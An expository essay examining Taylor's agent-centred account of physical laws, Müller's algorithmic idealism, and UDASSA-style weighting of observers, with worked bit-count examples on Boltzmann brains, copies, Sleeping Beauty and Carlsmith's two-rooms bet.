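Several computers can pass the test at once, so Taylor's agent can run on all of them. This is a natural way to treat exact copies, but it becomes awkward when they diverge. Suppose an agent has so far matched the computers at sensors 613 and 614, whose next inputs will be 1 and 0 respectively. If the agent then observes a 1, it has refuted "I effectively run on the computer at sensor 614". Before that step, the test gives no odds for the two outcomes. It also seems to require that there already be a fact about what "I" will observe, and with two candidates it is unclear whether there is one.

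The conditions are also too permissive. A box that only copied the agent's sensor readings and motor commands the moment they occurred would match the agent's inputs and outputs under every policy, yet few people would say that the agent runs on the box. This example supports Taylor's warning that her conditions may be incomplete. For a human being, comparing a record of nerve signals with what the person sees also requires a translation from one to the other, so the problem of writing the readout part remains.

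The agent can also test what program C runs by checking whether each recorded state follows from the previous one according to the program's rules. Rules for states that C can never reach remain untested. An agent could therefore find a computer it effectively runs on and then study the history to learn about its own program. Kosoy and Appel's agent works in the opposite order, starting with its source code and searching for the places where it runs. Taylor's order suits people better, because we can observe our bodies but don't have our source code.

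*Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* develops a theory of choice from this view. The agent in this theory believes that it runs on at least one computer, and decides by working out what each possible decision would imply, given its beliefs. The paper's first problem is whether to take a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill from a table.

### Knowing one's next action

If the agent knows that it runs on C and knows C's rules, it seems able to calculate what it is about to do and then do something else, which would contradict the hypothesis that it runs on C. Taylor takes this problem seriously because a similar argument does refute some simpler hypotheses. An agent can refute "I will take action A" by taking another action, and it can refute "I will take the action that f gives" in the same way, for any function f whose value it can calculate in time. Putnam used the same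 method to construct a sequence in which each term is the opposite of a predictor's forecast.

Her answer depends on timing. To find out what C does at step t, the agent simulates C for t steps. But the agent's thinking runs on C, so step t has passed by the time it has the result. It can use the result to change its later behaviour, but not what it did at step t.

Suppose a much faster computer outside C makes the calculation and displays the answer to the agent before step t. If the agent has resolved to do the opposite of whatever the display predicts, it will choose 1 when the display shows 0, and 0 when the display shows 1, so the computer has no correct answer to display. This limits what the computer can correctly show this agent, but it doesn't conflict with the claim that C follows fixed rules.

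Taylor shows that an agent cannot both know its next action and reliably do the opposite, which is enough to remove the contradiction. She concludes more broadly that an agent cannot know its action before taking it, but that is too strong as a general rule, since an agent that always outputs 0 could easily predict its next output.

The fast computer could still predict the agent correctly if it didn't reveal its prediction. From that computer's standpoint, the agent's future contains no alternatives. Taylor accepts that the alternatives exist only from some standpoints, including the agent's. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* defends a rival account of choice, calls a system a "choice machine" if its actions make sense as means to its goals, even though everything it will do is already determined. Taylor rejects his description of the agent from outside as a view from nowhere, but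 she doesn't expect to disagree with him about the result of any experiment.

### Lost in an amusement park

Taylor describes two ways to think about being lost in an amusement park. You might say that you don't know where you are, which takes the park's layout as given and treats you as the thing to find. Or you might say that you are right here and don't know where the entrance is. The second way has the advantage that you can point to yourself but not to the entrance. You may also know how to get to the Ferris wheel, the food stand and your backpack, and a map of these places is useful even if you can't connect it to the entrance.

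Taylor thinks many philosophers who ask where observers fit into the universe treat themselves as lost in the first sense. They begin with a complete description of the universe and assume that "I" occupy one of its observers' bodies at random. She finds this strange, and asks when and where the random placement happens. One can reply that no placement has to happen, because we can treat every place as equally likely without supposing that anyone was dropped into one. Hutter's universal self-sampling assumption can be read this way.

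She also objects that the language of physics contains no definition of an observer, so it is unclear how anyone could find the observers in a physical description. An agent that starts from its own position already has at least one observer. It can say where it is, and that the Earth is underneath it, without consulting an equation for the universe, and it then finds physics relative to itself.

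You still need to connect the two maps if you reverse the search. If the park has 1,024 equally likely places where you might be, it takes 10 bits to mark your position on the official map. If you have only your own map, it also takes 10 bits to place the entrance on it, because the same displacement separates you from the entrance. But with only your own map, you can find your backpack before you have those 10 bits.

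Solomonoff induction combines the two directions. A hypothesis that includes physics generates a universe and then locates the observer in it. But from the start, the reasoner keeps or rejects the hypothesis based on its own observations, and in that respect the method works as Taylor recommends.

### Other people

Starting from one agent's own position makes it harder to account for other agents. Taylor acknowledges that her account is "near-solipsistic" so far, since it describes a single agent thinking about the world, and that it still needs a definition of other agents. Solomonoff induction has a similar gap. A program that prints the log of sensor 613 may simulate a person reading sensor 20, but the method works the same whether or not that person observes anything.

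Taylor suggests that two agents could each begin with their own account and then build a joint one that treats them alike. In the toy universe, describing the two logs separately takes 550 bits each, or 1,100 in total. A joint description needs the world program and the readout part only once, so it takes 500 + 40 + 10 + 10 = 560 bits. Each agent still builds its own model from the data that reach its own senses.

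This is more convincing as an explanation of how two observers can share a physical theory than as an argument that there are two observers. The same 560 bits would describe the logs of two unattended thermometers. "I effectively run on C" doesn't extend easily to other people either. You can check whether a computer's inputs match your own observations, but you have to ask other people whether the inputs match theirs, and then assume that their answers report observations. This common assumption is probably a good one, but relying on it isn't the kind of test that Taylor uses elsewhere.

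She allows for observers larger than one person. The process that tests a theory could be a scientific community whose members share their results, though she thinks a solitary Robinson Crusoe could do science without one.

### Is the agent redundant?

If C's circuits explain everything the motor does, the agent may seem epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects of its own and adds nothing to the explanation. Taylor replies that physics is supposed to explain observations, using hypotheses that an agent can test. Someone who denies that there are observations has left out the thing to be explained. Most people who would deny them still believe in scientific observation, and Taylor points out that a scientific process also carries out tests and registers results, so it counts as an agent in her sense.

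One might still worry that the motor's movement has two causes, the agent's decision and C's output. Taylor considers how one could cause the movement without the other. At an earlier time, the agent could install a circuit that overrides C's output at time t. The earlier decision then causes the movement, and nothing the agent decides at time t affects it. If the agent installs no such circuit, its decision at time t causes the movement. Only one of these can happen, so no two of the agent's decisions ever cause the same movement.

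This removes one possible contradiction, but it doesn't show that the agent adds anything to C. A physicalist can say that the agent's decision and C's calculation are the same event described in two ways, which would also explain why they never conflict. Taylor's stronger reply, about evidence, requires only that something in the world has observations and tests theories with them, and that something could be C.

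Others suggest that physics needs no agent, because automatic recorders can make most of the observations. Taylor replies that they would then need to explain in physical terms what a recorder is. A rock is a recorder in a loose sense, because it carries traces of its past, but those traces are not data for any theory until something examines the rock.

Taylor makes a similar point about hammers. A hammer can be made of stone, iron or wood, but it is a hammer because someone can swing it to apply a lot of force at once. This definition refers to a possible user, and a person without arms couldn't use an ordinary hammer this way. If "recorder" works like "hammer", the definition of a recorder refers to the observer that the recorder was meant to replace. One can object that a thing may have a function without having a user, as a heart does when it pumps blood. Taylor doesn't rule out such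 an account of function, but she thinks its supporters still have to provide it.

The discussion under *Solipsism is Underrated* reaches the same point. The comment about "my observations" argues that even if only the outputs of measuring devices count as data, someone still has to say how physics maps onto those outputs. It compares this to the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes come with felt experience. A reply says that this is much more like the "easy problem" of explaining what a system does, and that pointer positions are very different from felt experiences.

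The reply is right about the difficulty of the task, since an engineer can specify which voltages in a digital thermometer count as a 1 without solving any mystery about consciousness. Taylor says only that the problems are similar. Her point about the rock still holds, because a theory has to be judged against a particular set of records, and a list of everything in the universe that stores information doesn't specify which set. A computer that receives the log of sensor 613 and uses it to choose between theories does specify this, whether or not it has any experiences.

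## The view that the external world is derived from observations

Taylor starts from an agent's observations to explain what physical laws mean, but she doesn't say what produces those observations. In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) proposes that an observer's next observation has the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it, and that this probability depends only on the observer's present state. His proposal doesn't require any world program to be true. Müller then tries to prove that observers will still seem to live in an external world with simple laws.

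Solomonoff induction is normally a way to predict an unknown process, but in this view it is the process itself. The view is now called algorithmic idealism, and Müller's (2025) paper of that name gives a less technical account of it. The case for it begins with questions about the future that physics doesn't answer.

### What physics leaves open

Müller imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor, a physicalist, replies that this isn't a real question, because a human being is here now, a computer will run a simulation later, and there are no further facts. Trying the procedure on other people wouldn't answer the question, since every simulated person would report having woken up, even one who was really a new person with false memories. Müller finds it absurd that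 there could be nothing to say about what to expect from a procedure that someone can undergo. A physicalist need not agree, because Müller is assuming that one definite thing will happen to "the patient".

Jones and Müller (2024) describe a simpler case in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*. A machine duplicates a woman called Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Classical physics predicts what each body will do and report, but those predictions are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that Freya might give beforehand to seeing green. An outside observer cannot test the probability she chooses, as with the two sensors that shared a past.

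The philosopher Adam Elga defends the obvious answer, which is to count the copies and give each an equal probability. Jones and Müller give an example in which this rule has strange results. Freya and Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory where someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine duplicates Freya but not Wigner. Across 1,000 such laboratories, about 1,000 copies of Freya wake after heads and 500 after tails, so her probability for tails is 1/3, while Wigner's is 1/2. By this rule, Freya should pay 66 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar on heads, and Wigner should refuse it, although they know the same facts about the coin. If heads produces M copies of Freya, her probability for tails is 1/(M + 1), or 1/1,000 for 999 copies.

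Philosophers disagree about whether 1/3 or 1/2 is right in the closely related Sleeping Beauty problem. Counting also gives no answer for infinitely many copies, because they cannot all have the same positive probability. The answer therefore depends on a measure, a rule for dividing probability among copies, which physics doesn't supply. Müller notes that some plausible alternatives to counting lead to very different conclusions.

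Jones and Müller call the general difficulty Restriction A (A for agents). It applies when a physical theory does not, or cannot, give joint predictions for the future observations of all the agents in a situation. In Freya's case, she has no prediction even for her own future observations.

In a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961, a friend measures a particle in a sealed laboratory, while Wigner, outside, describes the friend and the particle as one quantum system. Bong and colleagues later devised a version with two friends inside laboratories and two observers outside. If locality holds and the choice of measurement doesn't depend on earlier events, no single probability distribution over all four observers' results can reproduce what quantum theory predicts for the outside observers.

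Müller thinks a theory is defective and needs repair if a single agent can't use it to work out what to expect. But he accepts the restriction for several agents, because in his view they don't always share a world.

### The postulate and the bit model

The 2019 paper's single postulate is that the forecasts of Solomonoff induction are the actual chances of an observer's next observation. The later paper splits this into two postulates. The first is that at any moment you are in a "self state", an abstract pattern that determines everything there is to say about your past and future. The second is that another self state follows, and its objective chance is the probability that a universal method of induction would assign it. This chance isn't anyone's degree of belief, so an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of next experiencing a fall even if it is too simple to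 believe anything.

The bit model is the simplest way to make this exact. An observer's state is a finite binary string x, which stands for all the information in the observer, including unconscious memories. The next state is x0 or x1, and the chance of adding the bit a is

P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x),

where P is the universal prior M with Solomonoff's rescaling, so that the two chances add up to 1. Take the observer who has seen 20 alternating bits, and suppose again that only the three programs in that example matter. The next bit continues the pattern with a probability of about 99.999%. Solomonoff would use this number to forecast whatever was producing the bits. For Müller, it is the chance itself, and nothing else is producing them.

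The individual bits have no fixed meaning. Swapping all the 0s and 1s, for instance, leaves the set of possible priors unchanged. An obvious fault of the model is that each state contains all the earlier ones, so nobody ever forgets anything. Müller calls these postulates "deficient" and uses them as an approximation for cases where memory loss doesn't matter. He wants to replace them with a version that allows forgetting, and was still working on one in 2025.

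The chances also depend on which universal machine is chosen. Müller allows any machine, as long as one keeps to it, and counts only results that hold for every machine as predictions. He compares this with the move from Newton's physics, which fixes outcomes, to quantum theory, which fixes only their probabilities. His own theory fixes only a set of probability distributions. In an imaginary dialogue, a critic asks for the actual chance that a regularity will continue after n observations, and a defender replies that nature doesn't contain enough structure to determine the number.

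This position is consistent, but its firm predictions are only about the long run, because for any particular state one can choose a machine that gives the next bit almost any probability. This is a serious drawback, since Freya and the patient want to know what happens next.

### How a lawful world appears

Müller's main theorem concerns any computable rule μ that fixes the probability of each next bit, with K(μ) as the length of the shortest program for it. With probability at least

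2^-K(μ),

the chances P(b | x) get closer and closer to μ(b | x) for both values of b as the observer's string x grows. In Solomonoff's convergence theorem, μ produces the data and the forecasts approach μ. Here the bits come from P, and P may settle into behaving like μ. Müller calls this "inverse Solomonoff induction".

The proof has three main steps:

1. Suppose for a moment that the bits came from μ. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's forecasts would converge to μ on a set S of infinite streams that has probability 1 under μ. On these streams, the probability missing from M's forecasts also shrinks to zero, so the rescaled forecasts of P converge to μ too.
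2. As in the proof of Solomonoff's theorem, M(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) × μ(x) for every finite string x. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so the same is true of P(x).
3. An inequality that holds for every finite beginning also holds for sets of infinite streams. The probability of S under P is therefore at least 2^-K(μ) × 1.

The guaranteed minimum probability is 1 in 4,096 for the 12-bit program "alternate" and 2^-550 for the 550-bit program that prints the log of sensor 613. Each extra bit halves this minimum, although the true probability may be higher.

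Müller derives an external world from μ, the rule for the observer's next bit, by looking at the computation that the shortest program for μ performs. The machine works through many internal steps, reads random bits when the rule involves chance, and occasionally adds a bit to the observer's string. Modeling the rest of this computation helps observers predict their next bit, much as people who see a tiger approaching reason about the tiger. The computation also starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. He thinks of the computation as a very useful fiction and doesn't suppose that a machine is running it anywhere.

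The program for μ must specify which part of the computation is the observer's state, so K(μ) covers both the world and the observer's place in it. In the toy universe, that means the 500 bits of the world program and the 50 bits of the observer program. Müller doesn't need to add an observer program to a true theory of the world, but the length of the observer program still affects how likely an observer is to find such a world.

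The theorem does not show that observers will probably see a lawful world. The probabilities it guarantees for different rules need not add up to 1. Müller says he does not know whether the chances converge to some computable rule with probability 1, but he assumes from then on that they do converge.

The guarantees are also largest for worlds much simpler than ours, such as one where the observer sees only zeros. A defender could answer that anyone who asks about this is already in a complicated state, and that the postulate gives the chances from there on. This is a fair reply, but it explains only why laws persist once we have seen them. Müller also wants to explain why we should have expected to see them at all.

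### Sharing a world, and probabilistic zombies

Suppose that Alice lives in such a world and meets Bob. Two probabilities then describe Bob's future. The laws of Alice's world give the probability that his brain will record a given observation, which Müller calls P_3rd (for "third person"). The postulate gives P_1st, the probability that an observer in Bob's state will experience that observation. Müller has to prove that if Alice is almost certain to see Bob watch tomorrow's sunrise, then Bob himself has a high chance of seeing it, which a physicalist takes for granted.

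His proof assumes that Bob's record grows one bit at a time forever and never loses anything. Alice's world and the function that finds Bob's state in it are both computable, so P_3rd is too. The ordinary convergence theorem then applies, with P_3rd as the source. With probability 1 under P_3rd, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks to zero as Bob's record grows. In this sense, Alice and Bob come to share an objective world, to a good approximation.

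When Bob's record is short, the probabilities can differ widely. Suppose Bob's state is the log of sensor 20 after 100 symbols, and only two programs matter: the 550-bit program that simulates the universe and the 108-bit list program, which gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next symbol. The list program has 2^442 times as much weight. In Alice's world, it may be certain that the sensor will read 1 next, but an observer in Bob's state has an almost even chance of seeing 0. The simulating program becomes shorter than the list program at the 543rd symbol, and the probabilities nearly agree within about ten more symbols.

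Müller calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie" for Alice as long as P_1st and P_3rd disagree. He expects this whenever Bob's state is much less complex than P_3rd, whose description includes both the laws of Alice's world and Bob's location. He argues for this condition but does not formally prove it. In the toy case, the change comes at the 543rd symbol only because of the machine we chose, so we cannot use the theory to tell when an actual person stops being a zombie.

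The later paper renames zombies "changelings", after the substitute children of European folklore, because nothing suggests that they lack consciousness. For example, someone watching a simulated woman called Charlie adds a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit outside her house. Just before she sees it, her state is the same as it would have been without the rabbit, so she is still likely to go on to an ordinary day. The Charlie on the screen who sees the rabbit is an improbable successor to the earlier one.

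Bob's death breaks the assumptions of the proof in another way. In Alice's world, a meteorite may have a 99% chance of killing him, but in the bit model every state has a successor, so an observer in Bob's state always experiences something next. Müller calls this "subjective immortality". He suspects that Bob survives with his memories intact only because the model leaves out forgetting, and says that his theory cannot yet predict what Bob would experience.

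Müller denies that his view is solipsistic, on the grounds that every possible self state exists mathematically and none is more real than the others. His theorem shows that two sets of probabilities agree, which is all he claims to need. But it doesn't establish that anyone has Bob's experiences. It applies equally to the log of an unattended thermometer, and Müller uses the planet Earth as an example of a self state.

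### Boltzmann brains

In a large enough universe, random movements of matter will occasionally assemble a brain with detailed false memories of a life on Earth. Most such "Boltzmann brains" would soon see chaos or fall apart. Some cosmological models imply that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary brains. Under these models, if we give every brain in our present state an equal chance of being ours, we should expect chaos at any moment. Some cosmologists reject the models because we don't see this chaos.

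Müller supposes that 10^90 Boltzmann brains are in exactly the same state x as one ordinary person, Bob. He says that someone in state x cannot meaningfully ask which of these they are, because they are the state itself, which occurs in all of them. They can still ask whether their next observations will be Bob's or a Boltzmann brain's. To answer this, Müller compares the algorithmic probabilities of the two continuations rather than counting the copies of x, which would favour the Boltzmann brains by 10^90 to 1.

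The toy universe shows why the number of copies matters little. Let x be the first 1,000 symbols from sensor 613, and suppose the same universe also contains 2^1,299 random fluctuations, each holding 1,000 random bits. About 2^299 of them, or roughly 10^90, match x by chance. A program that picks out one fluctuation needs 500 bits for the world, 40 for the readout and 1,299 for the address, which makes 1,839 bits in total. Together, the programs for all the matching fluctuations have a total weight of 2^299 × 2^-1,839 = 2^-1,540. The program for the real sensor has a weight of 2^-550, which is 2^990 times as much.

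Making the universe 1,024 times larger would produce 1,024 times as many matches, but it would also add 10 bits to each address, so the total weight would stay the same. Müller goes slightly too far when he calls the number of copies completely irrelevant, because it does enter the sum, even though the longer addresses cancel its effect here.

A program could avoid these long addresses by searching the universe for a fluctuation that matches x. Müller answers that such a program has to contain a complete description of x, and is therefore too complex. This argument seems less secure, because the log of a real sensor has a short description, the 550-bit program we already have. A longer program could run that one to print the first 1,000 symbols, then search for a fluctuation that matches them and print what comes next there. If the extra instructions took 40 bits, the chance of chaos would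 be about one in a trillion, which is small but much larger than 2^-990.

So Müller's advice to expect an ordinary day still looks right on any natural choice of machine. But by his rule a prediction must hold on every machine, and on some machines the instruction to switch to a fluctuation would be very short. His published argument also doesn't help people who doubt their memories and want an independent reason to trust them. It applies induction to whatever memories they have, true or false, and relies on the postulate to make the result a fact about what will happen.

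If he is right, cosmologists cannot reject a model because it contains too many Boltzmann brains. They would need some other evidence against it.

### Copies and simulations

The same reasoning applies to Freya, but it doesn't give her a definite probability of seeing green. If the blue and green rooms are equally easy to describe on one universal machine, her chance of seeing green is about one half, as it was for a reading shared by sensors 613 and 614. On another machine, the green room has the shorter description and the chance is higher. Only results that hold on every machine count, so the theory makes no prediction here. Freya still has no reason to prefer one bet to another, as was the case under classical physics, which allowed any probability. Müller's approach is more useful when one continuation is much simpler than the other, as with the ordinary day and the pink rabbit.

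This view also leads Müller to reject a step in the well-known argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, the inference that if most minds like ours are simulated, each of us probably is. He replies that the number of simulations doesn't determine what we will see. He argues that we should expect whatever induction predicts from our present state, so we should not expect the Moon to vanish and a programmer to appear in its place.

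Müller's conclusions about how to treat simulated people depend on whether information enters the simulation from outside. If none does, the simulation is closed, and Müller thinks that running it only displays a world that exists mathematically anyway, as a film displays events that have already happened. In his view, stopping it would therefore kill nobody, and running one that contains torture would cause no additional suffering. If programmers intervene or talk to the inhabitants, the simulation is open. The simplest account of the inhabitants' states then includes the programmers' world, and what the programmers do affects what the inhabitants experience.

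One can object that algorithmic probability is a fixed mathematical function, so nobody's actions can change it, whether the simulation is open or closed. Müller answers that in an open simulation our decisions are part of the computation that determines the inhabitants' chances, and he relies on the view that people can make real choices even if laws govern everything they do. That reply has some force, but the moral difference between the two cases then depends entirely on the postulate. Müller calls the theory's current form deficient, so it would be reckless to rely on it to justify running a closed simulation of someone in pain.

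Müller advises the dying patient to "be hopeful". The patient may experience the simulated world, and this is more likely if that world is simple than if the company has designed an elaborate paradise. Paying the company may have been unnecessary, because the simulated world exists mathematically in any case. Müller offers this only as a rule of thumb, on what he calls "the unlikely assumption that algorithmic idealism is true".

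### Turning a rule of inference into a law

People who use Solomonoff induction usually assume that the world determines what happens and the method only helps them guess what that will be. Müller explicitly rejects this view of his postulate. If it were only about good guessing, he says, an unknown physical world would still determine what happens to the patient. He means the postulate as a law of nature that replaces the laws of physics at the most basic level, although nobody could use it for practical calculations.

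His main evidence is that the postulate agrees with physics wherever we can test physics. The argument assumes that an algorithm could, in principle, take a description of any experiment with discrete outcomes and compute their probabilities. Müller considers this assumption fairly harmless but says its details still need work. If it holds, the chances in the bit model approach the physical ones as an observer collects data. He hopes this agreement will justify trusting the theory in cases we cannot test together, such as waking up in a simulation.

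However, this agreement does little to support the law, because it follows from the convergence theorem, which physicalists can also accept. A physicalist who treats Solomonoff induction as a rule for forming beliefs would make the same forecasts in every ordinary experiment. The two views give different forecasts only in private cases, such as Freya's, where people cannot pool their results. Going from "a good reasoner would expect this" to "this is what will probably happen" therefore requires an assumption that someone who already believes in a physical world does not obviously need to make.

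Müller proposes quantum theory as a further test, since an account of the world that starts from observers should predict some quantum effects. In one such effect, two distant devices each receive one of two settings and return +1 or −1. A certain combination of their average results cannot exceed 2 if the devices only follow instructions they shared beforehand, but quantum theory allows values up to about 2.83. Müller describes an ordinary computable world in which Alice runs this experiment. In half the runs, her state returns to what it was before the run, and the run repeats without her knowing. The results she remembers give a value of 4.

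He admits that this derivation is fairly speculative. It requires observers who can forget, which the bit model doesn't allow, and it assumes that something like his main theorem would still hold for them. A value of 4 is also more than quantum theory permits, so this kind of forgetting would not by itself explain why experimental values don't exceed 2.83.

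## How much it costs to specify the observer

Under Hutter's rule, every bit of the observer program counts against a theory. In Müller's view, the program's length affects how likely anyone is to find a lawful world. Estimates of that length look incompatible. Hutter locates a person in 111 bits, while Kosoy thinks the whole rule connecting physics to observations probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter guesses that the shortest program for those laws is about 16,000 bits long.

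Both can be right, because Hutter's figure doesn't include perception. If the locating part takes 111 bits and the readout part takes, say, 20,000, the locating part is short, but the whole rule is still longer than the laws. They therefore disagree about the length of the readout part, for which neither gives a figure.

Even the address depends on some terms that physics doesn't supply. Before a program can number the stars by age, it needs a test for what counts as a star, and similar tests for planets and people. Coordinates would avoid these tests. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic millimetre takes log2(4 × 10^89), or 298 bits. Picking out one millisecond since the big bang takes another 69. The total of 367 bits is 256 more than Hutter's, so his tests save bits only if they take fewer than 256 altogether. That seems too few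 to define a person. But the readout part may have to recognise people anyway, in which case the locating part could reuse the same code.

### A camera and a person

Suppose the data are the signal on a camera's output cable. The camera's electronics scan the pixels, turn brightness into numbers and send them out in order. The world program already simulates those electronics, so the readout part doesn't have to include them. Like the thermometer's readout, it still needs a voltage threshold and a sampling interval. It also needs a rule for calculating the cable's voltage from the underlying particles or fields, and a way to follow the cable, because the Earth's motion around the Sun at 30 kilometres a second would carry the cable away from any fixed point almost at once.

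A programmer might do this in 40 lines. At 50 bits a line, that is 2,000 bits, plus perhaps 40 for the threshold and the timing. These numbers are guesses, but a camera seems unlikely to need more than several thousand bits, which is well below Hutter's figure for the laws.

For a person, one candidate is the stream of impulses in the optic nerves, each of which has about a million fibres. The readout has to recognise a nerve impulse, follow the fibres as the head moves, and list the impulses in some order. If the order runs from one side of the nerve to the other, a short rule describes it. But if whoever recorded the stream had listed one eye's fibres in an arbitrary order, the readout would have to reproduce that order, which takes log2(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million bits. This choice about how to record the data would alone add over a thousand times as many bits as Hutter's figure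 for the laws.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that what we see arrives already sorted into things like milk and fire engines, with associations attached, rather than as raw signals. He sets this aside by imagining a robot that saves its camera images to a hard drive in its chest, and the estimate for a camera would apply to that robot. For a person, though, nobody knows how to write a rule that turns brain activity into a description of experience, so the rule's length is unknown. Kosoy's large estimate is plausible for a person's experience but less plausible for a camera.

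Even with a very long readout, physics would soon catch up with theories that predict less well. Suppose a person takes in ten megabytes, or 80 million bits, every second, and a world program predicts one per cent of these bits, which its best rival predicts no better than chance. The program then saves 800,000 bits a second, which offsets the 18.5 million bits in 23 seconds and a readout of a billion bits in 21 minutes. But some rivals print the same stream from another place in the universe, or from another universe. They predict the data equally well, so new data never make up for a longer observer program.

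### Weighing single moments of experience

In the late 1990s, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on his mailing list that program lengths could settle which observer one is likely to be. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, later wrote summaries of the idea. Its name, UDASSA, combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". It applies to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes within them. Each moment's experience e, including any memories, has the weight

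W(e) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p that output a description of e.

You should then expect to find yourself in a given moment in proportion to its weight.

Finney combined this with the view that only information exists. Carlsmith thinks the arithmetic doesn't require that view. Anyone who applies Solomonoff induction to their own observations already has to assign weight to locations within a world as well as to worlds.

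Unlike Solomonoff induction, UDASSA doesn't connect moments into lives. Dai, who has since rejected the proposal, gives an example in which a machine copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow, leaving three of you. You might put your chance of ending up as the original at 1/2, because the first copying was an even split, or at 1/3, because there are three people at the end. UDASSA assigns weights to the three final moments but gives no chance of passing from today's moment to any of them. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what to expect, and Müller's postulate fills it by assigning chances to the next state.

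### One observer or 1,024

Suppose that the shortest program for a certain observer takes k bits, and ignore longer ones. The observer weighs 2^-k. Now take an equally simple universe that contains 1,024 exact copies of this observer, and suppose a program needs 10 more bits to single out one of them. Each copy weighs 2^-(k+10), and together they weigh

1,024 × 2^-(k+10) = 2^10 × 2^-(k+10) = 2^-k.

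So copying an observer does not by itself make a universe more likely. If a fair coin decides whether a universe has one observer (heads) or 1,024 copies (tails), an observer who wakes up should still think heads and tails equally likely. Someone who counts every copy equally would put the probability of tails at 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%.

Counting locations equally is appealing because two observers with indistinguishable experiences seem to have no reason to favour one location over the other. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, thinks this principle of indifference may support some conclusions even in infinite scenarios. He prefers it to Nick Bostrom's method of reasoning as a random member of a "reference class" of observers, because the choice of class is arbitrary.

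But the 10 extra bits assume a program that first finds all the observers and then selects one by number. A program that uses coordinates needs the same 367 bits to point to an observer whether there is one copy or 1,024. Each copy then weighs as much as a single observer, and all 1,024 together weigh 1,024 times as much. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has defended UDASSA, reasons this way when he says that two copies of a person together weigh twice as much as one uncopied person.

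The universal prior includes both kinds of program, so the result depends on D, the number of bits it takes to recognise an observer. Numbering gives N copies a combined weight proportional to 2^-D, however large N is, while coordinates give them N × 2^-367. If D is 347, the two are equal at 2^20, or about a million copies. Below that, copying adds almost nothing, and well above it, the combined weight grows in proportion to N. If D is much more than 367, every copy counts from the start. But if the readout already contains the test for an observer, the test adds almost nothing to the program's length, and numbering contributes far more weight than coordinates. How much copies count therefore depends partly on the dispute about the readout.

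The choice between specifying an observer by coordinates and by number also affects the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of any earlier waking. Coordinates give all three possible wakings equal weight, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Numbering adds one bit to the description of each tails waking, which halves its weight and makes the probability of heads 1/2.

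The same applies to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity probably won't last long, because otherwise it would be surprising to find ourselves among the earliest humans. If a program specifies a century and then numbers the people alive in it, a century with 8 trillion people needs about 10 more bits per person than one with 8 billion, so the two centuries have the same total weight. Living in an early, thinly populated century is then not surprising, though it is if the program locates people by their coordinates instead.

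Unlike equal counting, weights based on description length also work for infinitely many copies. For example, suppose the copies are in numbered rooms and a prefix-free code for the addresses uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. Room 1 gets 1/2 of the total weight, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 get 1/32 each. The groups therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

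The drawback is that places with short descriptions get more weight. In the toy universe, suppose 3 bits are enough to specify the sensor on the tallest mountain, while any other sensor takes 11. The mountain sensor then weighs 2^8, or 256, times as much as any other. If all 1,024 sensors had identical readings, an observer at one of them should think there was about a 20% chance of being on the mountain, instead of the about 0.1% that equal weights would give.

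### Carlsmith's two rooms

Carlsmith is open to Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning, but he doubts that it helps much in working out who one is likely to be. He likes how UDASSA handles infinite universes and cases where nobody knows how to count observers. UDASSA may also keep a philosopher from becoming almost certain of a cosmological theory only because it contains more people in her situation, since extra people with long addresses add little weight. Carlsmith illustrates the hoped-for answer to the Boltzmann brain problem with a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal outside a library of every possible book. "The book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than the shelf number of the copy inside.

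What he finds hard to accept is that some people should count for more only because their location has a short description. He calls this "soul magnetism" and tests it with a bet. Someone wakes twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering the other waking. Carlsmith's imaginary machine reads three symbols instead of two, so each additional symbol divides a program's weight by three. In binary, 2 is written 10, one symbol longer than 1. On waking, the person should therefore be 75% confident of being in room 1. Now someone offers a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. It looks worth taking, because

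0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5.

But the observer will take it at both wakings and always lose $40 in total. Carlsmith doesn't believe he would walk out and find himself in room 1 three times out of four.

A defender could answer that experience would correct the mistake if people kept their memories. Someone who went through the experiment 100 times and recorded 50 visits to each room would have evidence for an observer program that treats the rooms equally. Their record would favor that program over the 75/25 one by about 0.2 bits per run, so after 100 runs the equal program would be ahead even if it were 20 bits longer. This answer doesn't help Carlsmith's sleeper, who remembers nothing, and whose belief that they are probably in room 1 looks like a plain mistake about how room numbers work.

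Some supporters say the weights measure how much they care about each observer and have nothing to do with probability. Carlsmith thinks this only moves the problem into ethics. Weighting people this way could mean giving a lollipop to the man in room 1 instead of saving the arm of the man in room 100, although both are equally real. This is a good objection to using the weights to decide whom to help.

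He also doubts that anyone can work out what the theory implies. The shortest program might not divide into a world part and an observer part. For instance, it could reuse the bits that specify the physics as coordinates, which would give one arbitrary place a very short description. Even if the parts are separate, there are many ways to pick out an observer. In one of his examples, ten identical people are in rooms numbered with the first ten primes, and the lower the room number, the larger the person's hat. Whether the person with the lowest room number or the one with the smallest hat has more weight depends on which description is shorter on the chosen machine.

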